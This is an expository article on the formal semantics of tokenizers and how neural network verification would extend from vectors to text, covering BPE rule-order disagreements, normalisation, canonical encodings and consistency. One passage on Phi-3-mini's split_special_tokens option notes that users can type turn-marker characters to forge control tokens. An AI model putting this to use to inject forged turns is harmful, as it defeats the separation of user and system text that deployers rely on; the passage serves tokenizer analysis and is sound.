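# Formal semantics for tokenization and the verification of language models

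## What a language model reads and what a verifier proves

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for a given stretch of text, how probable each possible next piece of text is. The network does arithmetic on vectors of real numbers and has no access to letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into units called tokens, drawn from a fixed list called the vocabulary, and gives the network an integer ID for each token. It also turns output IDs back into text. Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues observe in *The Foundations of Tokenization* (2025) that tokenization is the only major step that the widely used end-to-end neural models have not fully absorbed.

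Neural network verification belongs to formal methods, the part of computer science that proves mathematically that programs and hardware do what their designers intended. A neural network verifier takes a network and a set of inputs, and tries to prove that every input in the set gives an acceptable output. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs somebody tried, a proof can cover infinitely many. These inputs are numbers, but most of what people want to prove about a language model concerns text, for example that a misspelling cannot change a spam filter's classification, or that no prompt of a certain form produces a certain kind of answer. Applying a proof about numbers to a claim about text requires an exact mathematical account of every step between the two, and researchers have written parts of that account.

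### From text to probabilities and back

A computer stores text as bytes, usually in UTF-8, the encoding 98.5% of websites used in 2025. Each of the eleven characters in "Hello world" takes one byte; in hexadecimal, H is 48 and the space is 20. Characters outside the basic Latin set take two to four bytes. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare et al., 2025) shows the opening of the *Rigveda* in Devanagari script, where the first letter, अ, takes the three bytes E0 A4 85. The vocabulary used in the example, cl100k_base, puts a token boundary after the second byte, so the first token alone doesn't correspond to any character. A vocabulary built from bytes can split characters this way, but it needs only 256 starting units to cover any input.

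Many tokenizers first normalise the text. Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's characters, allows "é" to be written either as one code point or as a plain "e" followed by a combining accent. The two look identical on a screen but have different bytes. The Unicode Consortium defines four normalisation forms that convert such variants to the same sequence of code points. Some normalisers go much further. *The tokenization pipeline*, part of the documentation of the software company Hugging Face, includes one that turns "Héllò hôw are ü?" into "Hello how are u?". Later steps cannot recover the accents. This partly helps verification. Two texts with the same normalised form give the network the same input, so a claim that accents make no difference can be proved without reasoning about the network. But the claim then depends on a setting in the tokenizer's configuration.

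Next the tokenizer splits the text into chunks, a step called pre-tokenization. "Hello world" becomes "Hello" and " world", with the space attached to the second chunk. A token cannot cross a chunk boundary, so in most tokenizers "New York" cannot be a single token, however common it is. The splitting rules vary between models. In *TokSuite*, a study of fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) note that GPT-2's rules split "we'll" into "we" and "'ll", while those of the multilingual model BLOOM allow it to be one token. GPT-4's rules break long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so 1337 becomes 133 and 7.

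Within each chunk, most current models apply byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts from single characters or bytes and joins adjacent units according to a ranked list of merge rules. Developers derive these rules beforehand from the pairs that occur most often in training text. The best-known alternatives are WordPiece and Unigram. In an example from Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025), the tokenizer for the small open model SmolLM3-3B splits "Hello world" into two tokens, "Hello" and " world", with the IDs 9906 and 1917. The software may then add special tokens that match nothing the user typed, such as a marker for the start of the sequence. For a chat model, a template also wraps the text in markers that separate the user's words from the model's.

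At this point the text is a list of integers, called token IDs. Their size has no meaning, so token 9907 need not be more closely related to token 9906 than to any other token. The model uses each ID only to look up a row in a table. That row is a vector of real numbers called the token's embedding. The table has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and in the *TokSuite* models it ranges from 259 rows to more than 256,000.

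The vectors go into a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. Its central operation is attention, which Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, write out for a single layer. The layer multiplies each embedding by three learned matrices to get a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. The result at position n is then

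hₙ = Σᵢ vᵢ · exp(qₙ·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qₙ·kⱼ),

a weighted average of the values at all positions up to n, in which a position counts for more the better its key matches the query at n. Real models stack dozens of such layers, with other operations between them. After the last one the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total.

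A sampling program then picks one token, either at random in proportion to the probabilities or by taking the most likely one. It appends the token's ID to the list and runs the network again. When generation stops, the tokenizer looks up the string for each new ID and joins the strings together.

In the notation of Gastaldi and colleagues, Σ is the alphabet of characters or bytes, and Σ* is the set of all finite strings over it. Δ is the vocabulary, and Δ* is the set of all finite token sequences. A tokenizer consists of two maps, an encoder τ from Σ* to Δ* and a decoder κ from Δ* back to Σ*. (These are unrelated to the encoder and decoder halves of some transformers.) They let both maps involve chance because some training methods vary the tokenization at random, but the encoders in common use always give the same tokens for the same string.

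### A tokenizer with three tokens

Real vocabularies are too large to reason about by hand, but a very small one shows most of the same behaviour. Let the alphabet be {a, b} and the vocabulary {a, b, ab}, with IDs 0, 1 and 2. The only merge rule joins the tokens a and b into ab wherever a stands directly before b.

| String | Before the rule | After the rule | IDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | a, b | ab | 2 |
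| ba | b, a | b, a | 1, 0 |
| abab | a, b, a, b | ab, ab | 2, 2 |

*Incremental BPE Tokenization* (Jiang and Gong, 2026) defines the general case the same way. Given rules r₁ to rₘ in order of priority, the encoder splits the string into single characters, applies r₁ everywhere from left to right, then r₂, and so on. Other definitions of BPE can give different tokens because they apply the rules in a different order, but this difference can't arise when there is only one rule.

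The strings "ab" and "ba" contain the same letters, but "ab" becomes one token, with ID 2, while "ba" becomes two, with IDs 1, 0. Adding a "b" to the end of "ba" gives "bab", whose IDs are 1, 2, so the new character changes an ID that was already there. Encoding "ba" and "b" separately and joining the results would give 1, 0, 1, so in general one cannot tokenize a text piece by piece. One can decode piece by piece, because the string for a sequence of tokens is always the strings for its parts joined in order. However, different sequences can decode to the same string, as 2 and 0, 1 both decode to "ab". A model that samples one token at a time can produce the sequence 0, 1, even though the encoder never does.

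### The verification problem

Proving a network correct requires a mathematical definition of correctness. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the example of a classifier for pictures of animals. The classifier should label dogs as dogs, but a mathematical definition of which pixel patterns are dogs would make it unnecessary. One can, however, define robustness, the requirement that small changes to a picture do not change its label. Most verification work concerns properties of this kind, which relate inputs to outputs without mentioning what they depict.

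The general form is as follows. Let f be the function that the network computes, P a condition on inputs and Q a condition on outputs. The verifier has to show that

for every x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds.

For robustness, P(x) holds when every pixel of x lies within a small distance ε of the corresponding pixel in a given picture, and Q(f(x)) holds when the label is still "dog". Verifiers usually look for a counterexample, an x for which P(x) holds and Q(f(x)) fails. If they can show that there is none, they have proved the property. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, states all its problems in this form, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025).

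Two small networks from Bollig show why sampling a few inputs is not enough. Both have two inputs, three hidden units and one output. The first computes exactly the larger of its two inputs. The second has the same shape but less tidy weights. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, so it appears to approximate the maximum. Three samples cannot establish that it stays within, say, 0.5 of the true maximum for all inputs between 0 and 10, because that range contains infinitely many points.

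A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, though it may report "unknown" when it can't reach an answer. VNN-COMP's scoring shows how much the field values soundness. A correct result earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns none, and a wrong result loses 150. However, soundness is always relative to a mathematical description of the network, which can be inaccurate. Many verifiers treat a network as a function on the real numbers, but the computer running it uses floating-point numbers and rounds at every step. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that such verifiers are not sound for the network as it actually runs.

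The main technique for getting sound answers quickly is bound propagation. It takes a range of inputs and computes, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds on each intermediate number that hold for every input in the range. The simplest version keeps only intervals. For a layer that computes Wx + b, *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives the lower bound as W⁺x̲ + W⁻x̄ + b, where x̲ and x̄ are the lower and upper ends of the input interval, and W⁺ and W⁻ hold the positive and negative weights. The formula multiplies positive weights by the lower ends and negative weights by the upper ends because those choices make the output smallest.

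*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a single neuron, f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + 3, as its smallest example. ReLU, the most common nonlinear step in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If x is between 0 and 1, then 2x − 1 is between −1 and 1, and ReLU's output is between 0 and 1. Adding 3 gives a result between 3 and 4, which proves that f(x) never exceeds 4 on this interval.

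Interval arithmetic loses information when the same variable appears twice. Suppose the network also subtracts x, so it computes g(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + 3 − x. For x between 0 and 1, the true values of g(x) range from 2.5 to 3. Interval arithmetic subtracts the range 0 to 1 from the range 3 to 4 and gets 2 to 4, because it treats the two terms as independent. A verifier that relies on it would have to return "unknown" for the true statement that g(x) stays below 3.75. More precise methods use bounds that are linear functions of the input. Between 0 and 1, ReLU(2x − 1) never exceeds x, so g(x) is at most x + 3 − x = 3, which proves the statement. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2025, uses linear bounds of this kind.

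A complete verifier either proves a given property or finds a counterexample. Bound propagation alone is incomplete. Intervals fail on g, and linear bounds fail in the same way on larger networks. The standard remedy is branch and bound, which *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes. When the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the input region, or splits on whether some ReLU's input is positive or negative, and computes new bounds for each part. It stops once it has verified every part or found a counterexample. For g, one split at x = 0.5 is enough, even with plain intervals. The bounds are 2.5 to 3 on the left half and 2 to 3.5 on the right, all below 3.75. The number of parts can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so a complete verifier often runs out of time on real problems.

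For language models, Agarwal and colleagues state the goal in the same form: for every w in a domain D, the model's output on w satisfies a requirement R. If D is all sequences up to some length, it is too large to check one by one, since a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 10⁵⁴ sequences of length ten. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that D must have some structure that a proof can exploit, such as a description by a finite automaton. Their definitions use the vocabulary as the alphabet, so w is already a sequence of tokens and the problem does not include the step from text to tokens.

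### What a formal semantics is

A proof about a program needs a definition of what the program means. A formal semantics provides one by assigning a mathematical object, usually a function or a truth value, to every expression or program in a language, precisely enough to check a proof against it.

The expression x + 1 > x shows why this is necessary. If x ranges over the mathematical integers, the expression is true for every x. If x is an 8-bit unsigned integer, as in many programs, it is false for x = 255, because adding 1 to 255 in eight bits gives 0. The expression alone does not determine which reading applies. In SMT-LIB, the common input language of a large family of automated theorem provers, the type of each variable determines the reading, and the standard defines what every operation does on every type. A formula therefore has the same meaning in every prover that follows the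 standard, so if two provers give opposite answers, one of them has a bug.

Neural networks can have a semantics in this sense too. A file stores a layer as a matrix A, a vector b and the name of an activation function f. Bollig writes ⟦L⟧ for the function that the layer L denotes, which maps x to f(Ax + b), and defines the meaning of a network as the composition of the meanings of its layers. Verification tools long lacked an agreed definition. The first version of VNN-LIB, the language in which users write queries for network verifiers, had no formal semantics. As Roy and colleagues explain, this meant that nobody could prove that a verifier handles queries correctly, or that a program that rewrites a query preserves its meaning.

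The semantics of the three-token tokenizer fits in one sentence. The encoder τ reads the string from left to right, outputs the token ab for each "a" directly followed by a "b", and outputs every remaining character as its own token. This definition lets us prove facts about all of the infinitely many strings over {a, b}. ID 0 is never directly followed by ID 1 in the encoder's output, because the encoder joins every "a" with a "b" directly after it. Also, κ(τ(s)) = s for every string s, because the encoder only groups characters and never drops or reorders them.

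A guarantee about text for a real model would have to take the form

for every string s in a set S, Q(f(E(τ(s)))) holds,

where E is the embedding lookup and f the rest of the network. To prove it, one needs a definition of every part, and the definitions have to fit together. Several parts have one. Gastaldi and colleagues prove general theorems about pairs of maps τ and κ without committing to any particular algorithm. Jiang and Gong define the BPE stage exactly and leave the stages around it as they find them. The newest account is by Nidhögg (2026), in *Finitely Verifiable Segmentation*, who gives procedures that settle questions about all possible inputs, for instance whether two tokenizers cut every string in the same places. They work for any tokenizer whose cuts a finite automaton can check, and BPE and WordPiece both qualify. But a tokenization, for Nidhögg, is a set of cuts in a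 string of bytes. The names of the pieces are separate data, and it is from those names, the token IDs, that the model looks up its vectors.

Verifiers start after the text has been converted to vectors. In α,β-CROWN the set of inputs is a box of real-valued vectors, and VNN-LIB describes its inputs as arrays of numbers, so neither provides a way to specify τ or a set of strings. *TorchLean* (2026), a framework for defining and verifying networks inside the proof assistant Lean, lists preprocessing among the unstated conventions on which a guarantee about a network can depend. But no shared standard covers the whole path from the bytes of a text through normalisation, splitting, merging and special tokens to the vectors, in a form that a verifier accepts. Until there is one, anyone who wants to turn a proof about vectors into a claim about text has to supply and defend the missing definitions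 separately for each model.

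## How text becomes tokens, and why implementations disagree

BPE training builds a tokenizer's merge rules one at a time. It adds a rule for the adjacent pair of tokens that occurs most often, merges that pair throughout the training text, and repeats until the vocabulary is large enough. When the tokenizer then encodes a new string, several rules may apply to overlapping pairs. For example, if one rule merges a and b and another merges b and c, "abc" could be split into either ab|c or a|bc. A definition of the encoder must therefore specify which rule to apply first and where in the string to apply it.

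### Three ways to apply the same rules

*Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (Berglund and van der Merwe, 2023) extracts two definitions from existing libraries. Google's SentencePiece finds the highest-ranked rule that applies anywhere in the string, applies it once at the leftmost place, and then returns to the top of the list. Hugging Face's Python code for the GPT-2 tokenizer also picks the highest-ranked applicable rule, but applies it from left to right until it no longer applies anywhere, and only then returns to the top. Jiang and Gong use a third definition, a single pass through the list that never returns to an earlier rule, even if a later rule has created a place for it. They call this the standard semantics and credit it to Berglund and van der Merwe, although the Hugging Face definition in the 2023 paper does return to earlier rules.

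Suppose rule 1 joins ab and c, and rule 2 joins a and b. On the input "abc", rule 1 can't apply yet because there is no token ab. Rule 2 produces the tokens ab and c. Under both definitions from the 2023 paper, rule 1 now applies and produces the single token abc. The single pass doesn't return to rule 1, so it ends with ab and c.

SentencePiece and Hugging Face disagree on a different list, in which rule 1 joins ab and a, and rule 2 joins a and b. The input here is "abab", shortened from an example in the paper. SentencePiece joins the first a and b, which gives ab, a, b. Rule 1 now applies and outranks rule 2, so the result is aba, b. Hugging Face's code applies rule 2 everywhere it can before returning to rule 1, which gives ab, ab and leaves no single a for rule 1 to join.

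| Rules, in order | String | SentencePiece | Hugging Face (Python, GPT-2) | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab+c, a+b | abc | abc | abc | ab, c |
| ab+a, a+b | abab | aba, b | ab, ab | ab, ab |

In both lists rule 1 needs the token ab, which only the lower-ranked rule 2 creates. Berglund and van der Merwe call a list proper if every multi-character token that a rule joins is the product of a higher-ranked rule. They prove that on a proper list the SentencePiece and Hugging Face definitions give the same tokens for every string. The two can differ only when applying a rule makes a higher-ranked rule applicable, and on a proper list a new token can make only lower-ranked rules applicable. The tokenizer therefore uses the rules in order of rank, so the single pass gives the same tokens as well.

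Training produces proper lists, because the training program can't join ab to anything before it has created ab. *AdaptBPE* (2026) calls this a key property of learned vocabularies. But the lists that companies publish are not always purely learned. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) reports that the first 1,395 rules of Google's Gemma join only newlines, tabs and spaces, and appear to have been added by hand. Jiang and Gong reordered the rules of Llama 3.1 so that a single pass would match SentencePiece. Their method found no such order for Gemma 3, because of that model's rules for runs of newlines. Their smallest example of a list that can't be reordered to match has two rules, aa+a and a+a. On "aaaa", SentencePiece gives aaa, a, while a single pass gives aa, aa with the rules in either order.

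Long runs of whitespace cause trouble in practice. A commit message from llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models on ordinary computers, describes "weird behavior" in Gemma's Hugging Face tokenizer, which uses a token of 16 spaces instead of the longer space tokens. SentencePiece does not do this. The message gives no cause, so the behavior may or may not come from the order of the rules.

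The name "Hugging Face semantics" is probably also out of date. The 2023 definition describes Python code, but the company's main library is now written in Rust. In the source of *tokenizers 0.23.1* on docs.rs, the library keeps possible merges in a queue sorted by rank and then by position, which is SentencePiece's order.

### WordPiece and Unigram

BERT uses WordPiece and T5 uses Unigram. Neither method needs an ordered list of rules to encode a string. We can compare them with BPE using the vocabulary a, b, c, d, ab, bc, cd, abcd and the string "abcd".

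Suppose a BPE tokenizer has the merge rules b+c, a+b, c+d and ab+cd, in that order. On the string abcd, the first rule gives a, bc, d, and then no other rule applies. Berglund and van der Merwe use this list to show that even a proper list can contain a rule that never applies, in this case ab+cd. As a result, the merge rules never produce the token abcd, even though it is in the vocabulary.

WordPiece takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the string, removes it from the string, and repeats. Here the whole string is an entry, so the result is abcd. For "abcc" the result would be ab, c, c. BERT's version works word by word, marks every piece that continues a word, and replaces the entire word with an "unknown" token if at some point no entry matches.

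In Unigram, each token has a probability estimated during training, and the encoder picks the segmentation whose token probabilities have the largest product. Suppose the four single letters in abcd have probability 0.1 each, ab and cd 0.2 each, bc 0.18, and abcd 0.02. Then ab, cd scores 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, abcd scores 0.02, and a, bc, d scores 0.1 × 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.0018. The other three segmentations score 0.002 or less, so the encoder outputs ab, cd. Implementations find the maximum by dynamic programming because long strings have too many segmentations to list.

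A BPE tokenizer can also return abcd here if its ignore_merges option is on. The code of *tokenizers 0.22.2* on docs.rs shows that the library then looks up each chunk in the vocabulary before trying any merge rule, and returns a single token if the chunk is there. *TokTier* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) reports that Llama 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss use this option. The merge rules alone therefore do not define the encoder for these models, because they give the wrong tokens for any chunk that is in the vocabulary but that the rules fail to build.

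### The stages around the merges

*Delta Tokenizer* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) examines tokenizers that first pick out the strings of special tokens, then normalise, split and merge the rest of the text. The splitting rule is a regular expression, a pattern that describes where chunks begin and end.

A single option can determine whether the first stage recognises a special token. In the blog entry *20th August 2024*, Willison (2024) encodes the characters that mark the assistant's turn in Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. By default they become one token, with ID 32001, but with the option split_special_tokens switched on they become six ordinary tokens. Under the default, an untrusted user can type those characters and insert a real control token. A theorem about all user messages of up to 100 characters would cover forged turns under the default but not with the option switched on.

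Normalisation can change where the next stage splits the text. Zhang and Cao give the example of the Devanagari letter U+0958, which normalises to a base letter followed by a combining mark. If a slash comes after the letter, the splitting rule would put a boundary between the letter and the slash in the original text. In the normalised text, the slash follows the combining mark, and the rule puts the mark and the slash in the same chunk. One therefore has to normalise the user's text before working out its chunks.

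The splitting rule itself can differ between two tokenizers for the same model. The Hugging Face discussion *use_fast=False tokenizer broken* documents this for Mistral-Nemo-Base-2407, which lets users choose between a "fast" and a "slow" tokenizer. The fast one encodes ".wizards.NOT.RELEASE.APPLICATION" as four tokens, each a word with its dot attached. The slow one produces eleven because, according to a reply in the discussion, it still uses an old regular expression. Both results decode to the same text, so a user who looks only at the text won't notice the difference. The rule can also be missing. In *Have these quants had their pre-tokenizer fixed?*, smcleod reports that many converted Llama 3 files lacked it. llama.cpp then used a default rule and printed a warning that output quality would suffer.

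Hugging Face's library handles a character that is not in the vocabulary in at least three ways, depending on its settings. Suppose the vocabulary contains a, b and ab but not é, and the string is "aéb". If byte fallback is on and the vocabulary has tokens for single bytes, the library replaces é with the tokens for its two bytes, C3 and A9. If byte fallback is off and the developers have defined an unknown token, the result is a, unknown, b, and another option controls whether several unknown characters in a row become one token or several. With neither setting, the code on docs.rs skips é and runs the merge rules on what is left, so a rule for a and b turns "aéb" into the single token ab, the same result as for "ab". Both settings are off by default in this part of the library, so a developer who builds a tokenizer from scratch has to choose one to avoid losing characters.

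Chat templates add text that the user never sees. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* warns that a template should already contain all the special tokens the model needs, and that a tokenizer which adds its own may duplicate them and hurt performance. In *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer*, irvingjr reports that the template inserted the token marking the beginning of a sequence, and the call to the tokenizer inserted it again. Spacing can matter too. Mistral AI's documentation page *Tokenization* shows that the company's first template puts a space before the markers around a user's message, while the second and third do not.

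Mistral's own library, mistral-common, also differs from Hugging Face's transformers library. Mistral AI's *Demystifying Mistral's Instruct Tokenization & Chat Templates* explains that mistral-common converts a list of messages directly to IDs, whereas transformers first turns the list into one string and then encodes it. In that string, a marker from the template looks identical to the same characters typed by a user. pandora-s, in *[AUTO] CVST Tokenizer Badger*, added a notice to a model's page recommending mistral-common because Mistral had not tested the transformers tokenizer, which "might give incorrect results".

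Finally, the same rules can give different results in different versions of a library, because normalisation and splitting both depend on Unicode character tables. In *TokTier*, Zhang and Cao found that the Unicode 15.0 tables in their own code disagreed with the Hugging Face tokenizer's 16.0 tables on about 9,700 code points. In *Delta Tokenizer*, they compared a fast encoder named Gigatoken with the Hugging Face library on 3.8 billion web documents under eleven tokenizers. The results differed in 558 of 41.8 billion encodings. Zhang and Cao kept 554 of these cases, all of which involved a rare character that the two programs' Unicode tables treat differently.

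### What happens when text grows

Coding agents resend the whole conversation to a model at every step, usually with a little text added at the end. Reusing the old tokens would save work, but the new text can change them, as it did when "ba" became "bab" in the three-token example. In Llama 3.1's tokenizer, adding "line" to a text that ends in " pipe" replaces the last token with " pipeline".

The change can reach back further than one token. With the rules c+d, b+cd and a+bcd, the string "abc" encodes as a, b, c. Adding a "d" triggers all three rules in turn and produces the single token abcd. Berglund and van der Merwe extend this example to n rules, where one new character changes n tokens, and prove that added text never changes more than the last n tokens on a proper list of n rules. This limit does not depend on the length of the text, so a finite-state machine can carry out the merges.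 But real lists have tens or hundreds of thousands of rules, and Berglund and van der Merwe describe the limit as quite loose for them.

If a string encodes as t₁, …, tₖ, then the text spelled by the first j tokens encodes as exactly those j tokens. Jiang and Gong's algorithm relies on this fact and stores only the last token of each prefix's encoding. With the single rule a+b, the prefixes of "abab" are a, ab, aba and abab, and their last tokens are a, ab, a and ab. To recover the encoding of the full string, one takes the last entry, ab, then steps back two characters to the prefix "ab" and takes its entry, also ab.

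For each new byte, the algorithm has to find one new entry among the vocabulary tokens that match the end of the text. Jiang and Gong arrange these tokens in a tree and prove that those passing a simple test always form a single path from the root, with the correct token at its far end. A search then finds that token in O(log² t) steps, where t is the length of the longest token, so n bytes take O(n log² t) steps in the worst case. The result equals the single-pass encoding for every input. OpenAI's tiktoken library takes time proportional to n² on a long run of the letter a. A variant of the algorithm outputs each token as soon as no further text can change it, but runs about 10% slower.

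This guarantee covers only the merges. In the same tests on long runs of the letter "a", the regular expression of OpenAI's o200k tokenizer failed before BPE started. The program produces no tokens on such inputs, although the mathematical encoder τ is defined for every string.

*Delta Tokenizer* handles the stages before BPE as well. It keeps the tokens from the previous request and encodes only a window made up of the last 512 characters of the old text and the new text. It then looks for a stretch of matching old and new tokens that contains a boundary where the splitting rule always splits, such as between a letter and a digit that follows it. Since no chunk crosses such a boundary, nothing to its right can affect the tokens to its left, and the program can join the old and new sequences there. If it finds no such place, it widens the window, and if that also fails, it hands the uncertain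 part to the Hugging Face tokenizer. Zhang and Cao prove that the joined sequence equals a full encoding. In a replay of 56,052 real additions, all but three succeeded with the first window. The check is necessary, because fastokens, a rival program that reuses old tokens without checking them, returned wrong IDs for 78 of 279 requests.

### When the code is the definition

"Wrong" here means different from a fixed version and configuration of the Hugging Face tokenizer. The theorem in *Delta Tokenizer* uses the same reference, so a method that satisfies it would reproduce any bug in that version. The theorem also does not directly cover the program that implements the method. Zhang and Cao state in *TokTier* that their theorem does not prove their Rust, Python and CUDA code correct, and they test the code instead. About 15 billion comparisons of chunk boundaries found no differences in the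 final version.

Earlier rounds had found several. Sixty million artificial tests missed the mismatch between Unicode tables because the program that generated them used the older tables and could never produce the affected characters. Two hours of testing on real web text exposed it. In another case, the code sometimes merged two chunks into one. Comparing the final IDs did not reliably reveal this error, because a wrong boundary changes the IDs only if some merge rule applies across it. The tests also found an outside tokenizer whose output depended on what it had processed before. Its output was not a function of the text alone, so no definition of τ can describe it.

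Developers sometimes admit such gaps. A comment above the BPE code in *llama vocab*, a packaged source file from llama.cpp, says that the code simplifies Unicode handling and so "most likely does not work 100% correctly".

If the only full description of τ is a program, there are two ways to get a guarantee about every string in a set S. One is to prove the theorem about the program itself, including its regular-expression engine, Unicode tables and configuration files. The other is to write a mathematical model of the program, prove the theorem about the model, and test whether the two agree. The second is much easier, but the guarantee for the running system then depends on how well the tests check that agreement. If both had formal definitions, they could be compared on all inputs, as in Nidhögg's procedures. *Certified Splitting* (2026) proves that an algorithm can make this comparison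 for tokenizers that always take the longest match, if finite automata can describe both token sets.

With either option, the theorem holds for one version of the library, one rule list and one choice of settings. If any of them is updated, the theorem must be checked again, even if the network stays the same. Choosing a smaller S reduces the work. If S contains only unaccented Latin letters, digits and spaces, the four Unicode normalisation forms leave every string unchanged, byte fallback is never used with a vocabulary that includes these characters, and no user can type a special token that contains punctuation. The proof still needs exact definitions of the splitting rule, the merges and the chat template.

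## How tokens become text, and why one text has many encodings

Decoding only joins the tokens' strings, so it is much simpler than encoding. The difficulties come from using the two together. Developers train a model on the encoder's output and use the decoder to turn the model's output into text, so encoding a text and then decoding it has to return the original. The decoder also has to handle token sequences that a model can produce but the encoder never does.

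### What the two maps have to satisfy

Gastaldi and colleagues describe both τ and κ as stochastic maps. An ordinary function assigns one output to each input. A stochastic map f from X to Y assigns to each x a probability distribution over Y, written f(y | x), whose values add up to 1. A deterministic encoder is the special case in which one token sequence has probability 1. To compose two stochastic maps, one sums over everything that can lie between them. The probability that the text s comes back from the round trip as the text t is

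κτ(t | s) = Σ_δ κ(t | δ) · τ(δ | s),

where δ runs over all token sequences.

This notation makes it possible to say exactly when training on tokens is a sound way to learn a distribution over texts. Let p* be the true distribution of texts. Encoding the training data turns it into a distribution over token sequences, q* = τp*. Training on more and more data gives a series of models q₁, q₂, and so on. Suppose that they converge to q*, so that the probability of each token sequence approaches its true value. Statisticians call such a series a consistent estimator of q*. Users want text, so the developer decodes the models' output, which gives the distributions κq₁, κq₂, and so on. Gastaldi and colleagues prove that these converge to p* if and only if

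κτp* = p*.

A tokenizer is called consistent with respect to the true distribution p* if encoding p* and then decoding the result gives back p*.

The only nontrivial step in the proof is showing that decoding preserves convergence. If a sequence of probability distributions over strings converges to a probability distribution at every string, then the sum over all strings of the absolute differences from the limit also goes to zero. Applying a stochastic map can't increase that sum, so κqₙ converges to κq*, which equals κτp*. Since a sequence has only one limit, the decoded models κqₙ converge to p* exactly when κτp* = p*.

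Suppose that 40% of the texts in a small corpus are "café" and 60% are "cafe", and that the tokenizer's normaliser removes accents. The encoder maps both texts to the same tokens, which the decoder turns into "cafe". After encoding and decoding, "cafe" has a probability of 100% instead of 60%, so the tokenizer is inconsistent with respect to this corpus, and more training data will not fix this. The same tokenizer is consistent on a corpus without accents. Gastaldi and colleagues name normalisation and the "unknown" token as common reasons why an encoder maps different texts to the same tokens.

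A tokenizer is exact if κ(τ(s)) = s for every string s. Exact tokenizers are consistent with respect to every distribution. The converse also holds, because consistency with respect to a distribution that puts all its probability on a single string s requires κ(τ(s)) = s. Consistency with respect to just one distribution is weaker. If the round trip swaps two equally likely texts, it preserves the distribution but recovers neither text. Guarantees about text usually concern individual strings, so exactness is more useful for verification.

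Exactness prevents two texts from sharing an encoding, but one text can still have several, because κ may map many token sequences to the same string. Gastaldi and colleagues call this ambiguity.

### Counting the encodings

In the three-token example, the string "ab" has two encodings. In a string of n copies of "ab", no token spans two copies, so each copy can independently be one token or two, and the string has 2ⁿ encodings. For n = 10, there are 1,024 encodings, each between 10 and 20 tokens long. Only the encoding that repeats the token ab ten times is canonical.

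In this tokenizer, a token sequence is canonical if the token a never comes directly before the token b. Of the 59,049 sequences of ten tokens, 17,711 (30%) are canonical. For sequences of twenty tokens, the share is below 8%. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* that, in general, the canonical share shrinks exponentially with length.

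A token sequence δ is canonical if decoding it and encoding the result gives δ again, i.e. τ(κ(δ)) = δ. Vieira and colleagues give examples of non-canonical sequences from GPT-2's tokenizer. The tokens "th" and "e" are re-encoded as the single token "the", and "Th" and "ing" become "T" and "hing". The pair "Th" and "inging" becomes three tokens, "T", "hing" and "ing", so the canonical encoding is not always the shortest.

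With real vocabularies, the number of encodings depends heavily on the language. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) counts the encodings of sentences from a translation benchmark. A typical Bengali sentence has about 10⁶⁴ encodings under Gemma 3's tokenizer but only a few thousand under Qwen3's, which splits Bengali almost into single characters. Many Armenian sentences have only one encoding under Qwen3's tokenizer.

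These numbers are finite because every token counted here stands for at least one character, so an encoding can't have more tokens than the text has characters. Gastaldi and colleagues prove this for any decoder that works token by token and never turns a token into nothing. Many programs drop special tokens when they decode, so adding any number of them leaves the text unchanged, and every text then has infinitely many encodings.

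Ambiguity leaves two ways to state a guarantee about a set of texts S. The weaker one is the form given earlier, Q(f(E(τ(s)))) for every s in S, which covers only canonical encodings. The stronger one is

for every token sequence δ with κ(δ) in S, Q(f(E(δ))) holds.

If the only string in S is ten copies of "ab", the first statement covers one input to the network and the second covers 1,024. The first is enough if the network only receives the encoder's output.

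### Where non-canonical sequences come from

This ambiguity most often comes from the model itself. The softmax function gives every token a probability above zero, so every non-canonical sequence has some chance of appearing in the output, even though the training data contained none. Gastaldi and colleagues call this ambiguity spurious because it comes from the imperfect model and not from the texts. They distinguish it from the ambiguity that developers create on purpose by randomly varying the tokenization during training. In both cases, the probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that decode to it.

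In *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) measured how often models produce non-canonical outputs. They had models translate, correct or rephrase short Wikipedia texts, and ran each prompt 100 times with different random seeds. In German, between 5% and 19% of the outputs of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion were non-canonical. On school mathematics problems, the figures were 22% and 29%. In one example, the Qwen model translated a sentence about a Brazilian river into the same German text twice, once with 26 tokens and once with 28, because it split "südöstlichen" and "Brasilien" differently.

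Companies that sell access to closed models often do not show the tokens, but they charge by the token, which reveals the token count. Chatzi and colleagues found German outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that had identical text but different token counts. The version with more tokens cost up to 15% more. In Turkish and Swahili, one OpenAI model produced such a pair for at least 7% of the prompts.

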